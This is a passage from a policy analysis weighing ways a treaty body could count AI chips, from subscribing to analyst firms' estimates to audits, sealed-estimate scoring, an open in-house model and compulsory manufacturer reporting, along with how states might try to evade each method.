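The audits check whether an agency follows its procedures, not whether its prices are right. An assessor could follow every rule and still get a poor result from poor data. The audit reports are not always public. Expana (2025), a company that assesses commodity prices, had the accounting firm BDO review its work, but intended the report only for IOSCO and readers who accepted a disclaimer. IOSCO's principles also cover prices but not quantities. Mollet and Al Muhanna note that Platts's and Argus's estimates of OPEC production, which can also move the market, had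 no comparable outside check.

Most of the principles would suit a firm that estimates AI chip numbers. SemiAnalysis could publish the rules its analysts use to reconcile their supply and demand counts, and keep both original counts for an auditor, without publicly naming its sources. But oil price agencies had a strong commercial reason to comply, because contracts based on their prices were at stake. A treaty body's subscription would be worth far less to a research firm than its sales to investors and chip companies, so the firm might decline.

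### Company figures published as totals

World Semiconductor Trade Statistics (WSTS) avoids estimating sales for much of the chip industry by collecting figures from its members, which are chipmakers. It adds up the figures and publishes totals by product type and region, so the companies learn the size of their market without showing each other their sales.

Publishing only a total works best when many companies of similar size report. Suppose three makers of AI chips report 6 million, 1.5 million and 0.5 million units, and the published total is 8 million. The second company can subtract its own sales to learn that the other two sold 6.5 million. If it knows that the third is small, it can estimate its largest competitor's sales to within about 8%. Nvidia's dominance would cause this problem in a worldwide total for AI chips, as would Huawei's in a total for Chinese designs. Publishing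 once a year, or combining several kinds of chip, would protect the companies better but give everyone else less information.

To look for hidden chips, a treaty body would need individual companies' figures, but it could still borrow the practice of limiting who sees them. A small staff bound by confidentiality could hold each company's numbers, while member states received only totals and a list of unresolved discrepancies.

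Companies join WSTS voluntarily and submit their figures for a market report. Under a treaty, a company's figures could lead to an inspection or a production limit, so the treaty would have to make reporting compulsory and give someone the power to check the records.

### Buying the firms' estimates

Subscribing to the firms' estimates would be the quickest option for a treaty body. This needs no permission from member states, and an annual subscription could cost less than a single inspection. The body's staff would get detailed tables of chips and buyers but not the firms' sources, and normal licence terms would prevent staff from showing the tables to an accused state.

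China might well reject these firms because SemiAnalysis and IDC are American and TrendForce is Taiwanese. OPEC+ accommodated a similar concern when it arranged for a non-American firm to assess Russia and Venezuela. The treaty body could let each side nominate firms, but each firm would then have a reason to please the government that got it the contract. Averaging two such firms' figures might produce a political compromise rather than a good estimate.

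Subscribing is also the easiest option to manipulate. Today a chipmaker that misleads an analyst gains little except perhaps a competitive advantage. Once a treaty used the estimates, a state that wanted to hide 100,000 chips could have suppliers give analysts lower numbers. This would break no reporting rule, because nobody is obliged to tell an analyst the truth. If the treaty set future limits as a share of existing stock, states would instead have an incentive to make their stock look larger while it was being counted.

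### Auditing the firms in confidence

An auditor who signed a confidentiality agreement could examine how the estimates were made. Following IOSCO's example, the auditor would check whether analysts had applied their own method, recorded the evidence for each input and left the original counts intact. The auditor could also compare several firms' sources to see whether four similar estimates came from four contacts or one. The auditor would report those conclusions to the treaty body without naming the sources.

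Rival states might accept this more readily if each appointed one auditor and the two had to sign a joint report. But a firm with contacts inside TSMC would hesitate to show its notes to any government's auditor. It could replace names with codes, though the auditors would then have trouble confirming that the contacts were real. Some contacts would probably stop talking anyway, as IOSCO feared traders would.

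An audit trail would make some kinds of distortion harder. If an analyst cut an estimate by 20% the week before the treaty body used it, the auditor could ask what new evidence justified the change. But the auditor could not tell whether a contact had lied, so if a state gave the same false number to three firms, all three audit trails would look sound.

### Scoring sealed estimates

The treaty body could learn how accurate the firms are without seeing how they work. Every quarter, each firm would give a custodian a sealed copy of its estimates or publish a digital fingerprint of the file, a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed the file. When inspectors or chipmakers produced a real count, the custodian would open the old estimate and calculate the error.

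This would probably be the least controversial option, because neither state would have to trust a firm in advance. It would reveal only old figures, which have little commercial value left. Firms might still refuse, since a poor score would hurt their sales.

The treaty body would need many comparisons before the scores meant much. If a firm's errors are unrelated to each other, show no consistent bias and follow a normal distribution, then:

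relative uncertainty of the measured error ≈ 1 ÷ √(2 × number of comparisons)

With four comparisons, the treaty body would know the size of the firm's typical error only to within about 35%, and with 50, to within 10%. Quarterly estimates of one chip usually share the same assumptions, so 50 of them would give less precision than 50 independent estimates. Accuracy on one kind of chip would not guarantee accuracy on another. A firm could be accurate about Nvidia, which publishes its revenue, and still be badly wrong about Huawei.

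The rules would have to stop firms from improving their scores by being selective. A firm that sealed one high estimate and one low one could later open whichever proved more accurate, so the custodian should accept one file per firm and open all of it. The treaty body should choose which chips to check only after the firms have sealed their estimates. Otherwise firms would put their effort into the chips they expected the body to check.

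Even a firm with an excellent record could become less reliable once a treaty depended on its estimates. It would have earned that record when few people had a reason to deceive its analysts.

### Building an in-house model

A treaty body that built its own model could show member states every assumption. Epoch AI's public datasets and code would be a good starting point. Russia dismissed the estimates of North Korea's fuel imports partly as American modelling, which would be harder to say of a model built by both Chinese and American analysts. The two sides could agree on ranges for yields, prices and chip lifetimes before anyone knew which countries the result would embarrass.

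The drawback is that staff could use only inputs they could share, and those are often poor. For example, public prices for Google's TPU v7 conflict. To get better inputs, such as TSMC's packaging records, staff would need the power to demand them.

An open model would also show states how to evade it. If it inferred output from high-bandwidth memory, a state could shift production towards chips that use other memory, as Huawei seems to have done with the Ascend 950PR for reasons unrelated to a treaty. If it relied on capital spending, companies could move purchases into subsidiaries that do not publish accounts. The team could reduce this risk by changing some of its checks without notice, but each secret check would reduce the openness that made the model acceptable.

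### Making manufacturers report

The most reliable figures would come from the companies that make the chips. A treaty could require TSMC, SMIC, memory makers, chip designers and server manufacturers to report their output and sales by model. Most of them already keep these records for their accounts, and national law could make false reporting a crime.

The treaty body could then compare reports from different stages of production, much as the IAEA matches one state's exports of nuclear material with another's imports. Suppose TSMC reports that it packaged 1,000,000 chips for Nvidia, which reports 930,000 sold and 50,000 in stock:

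unexplained chips = 1,000,000 − 930,000 − 50,000 = 20,000

Investigators could ask both companies about the 20,000. A company that wanted to hide chips would need its suppliers and customers to falsify matching records.

This is the most intrusive option, and governments would resist it more than they would a subscription. Packaging and sales records would reveal product plans, prices and perhaps military customers. The confidential staff could protect some of this information, but a leak from one office could expose data from the whole industry. TSMC would also need a special arrangement, because China would not accept Taiwan as a member state.

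Compulsory reports can still be false. OPEC members report their own oil production to an international database, and Mollet and Al Muhanna describe how Iraq's oil ministry reported almost exactly 4.36 million barrels a day every month from September 2017, which they took as a strong sign of manipulation. Inspectors would therefore need to visit chip factories and compare the reports with production logs and serial numbers.

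Matching companies' records works less well if every company in the supply chain answers to the same government. Nvidia depends on suppliers in Taiwan and South Korea, so the United States would need foreign help to hide Nvidia's chips. Huawei increasingly uses processor dies from SMIC and memory made in China, and Beijing could tell all of these companies what to report. An independent estimate of SMIC's output would then be especially valuable, because no foreign company would have records to compare with Huawei's.
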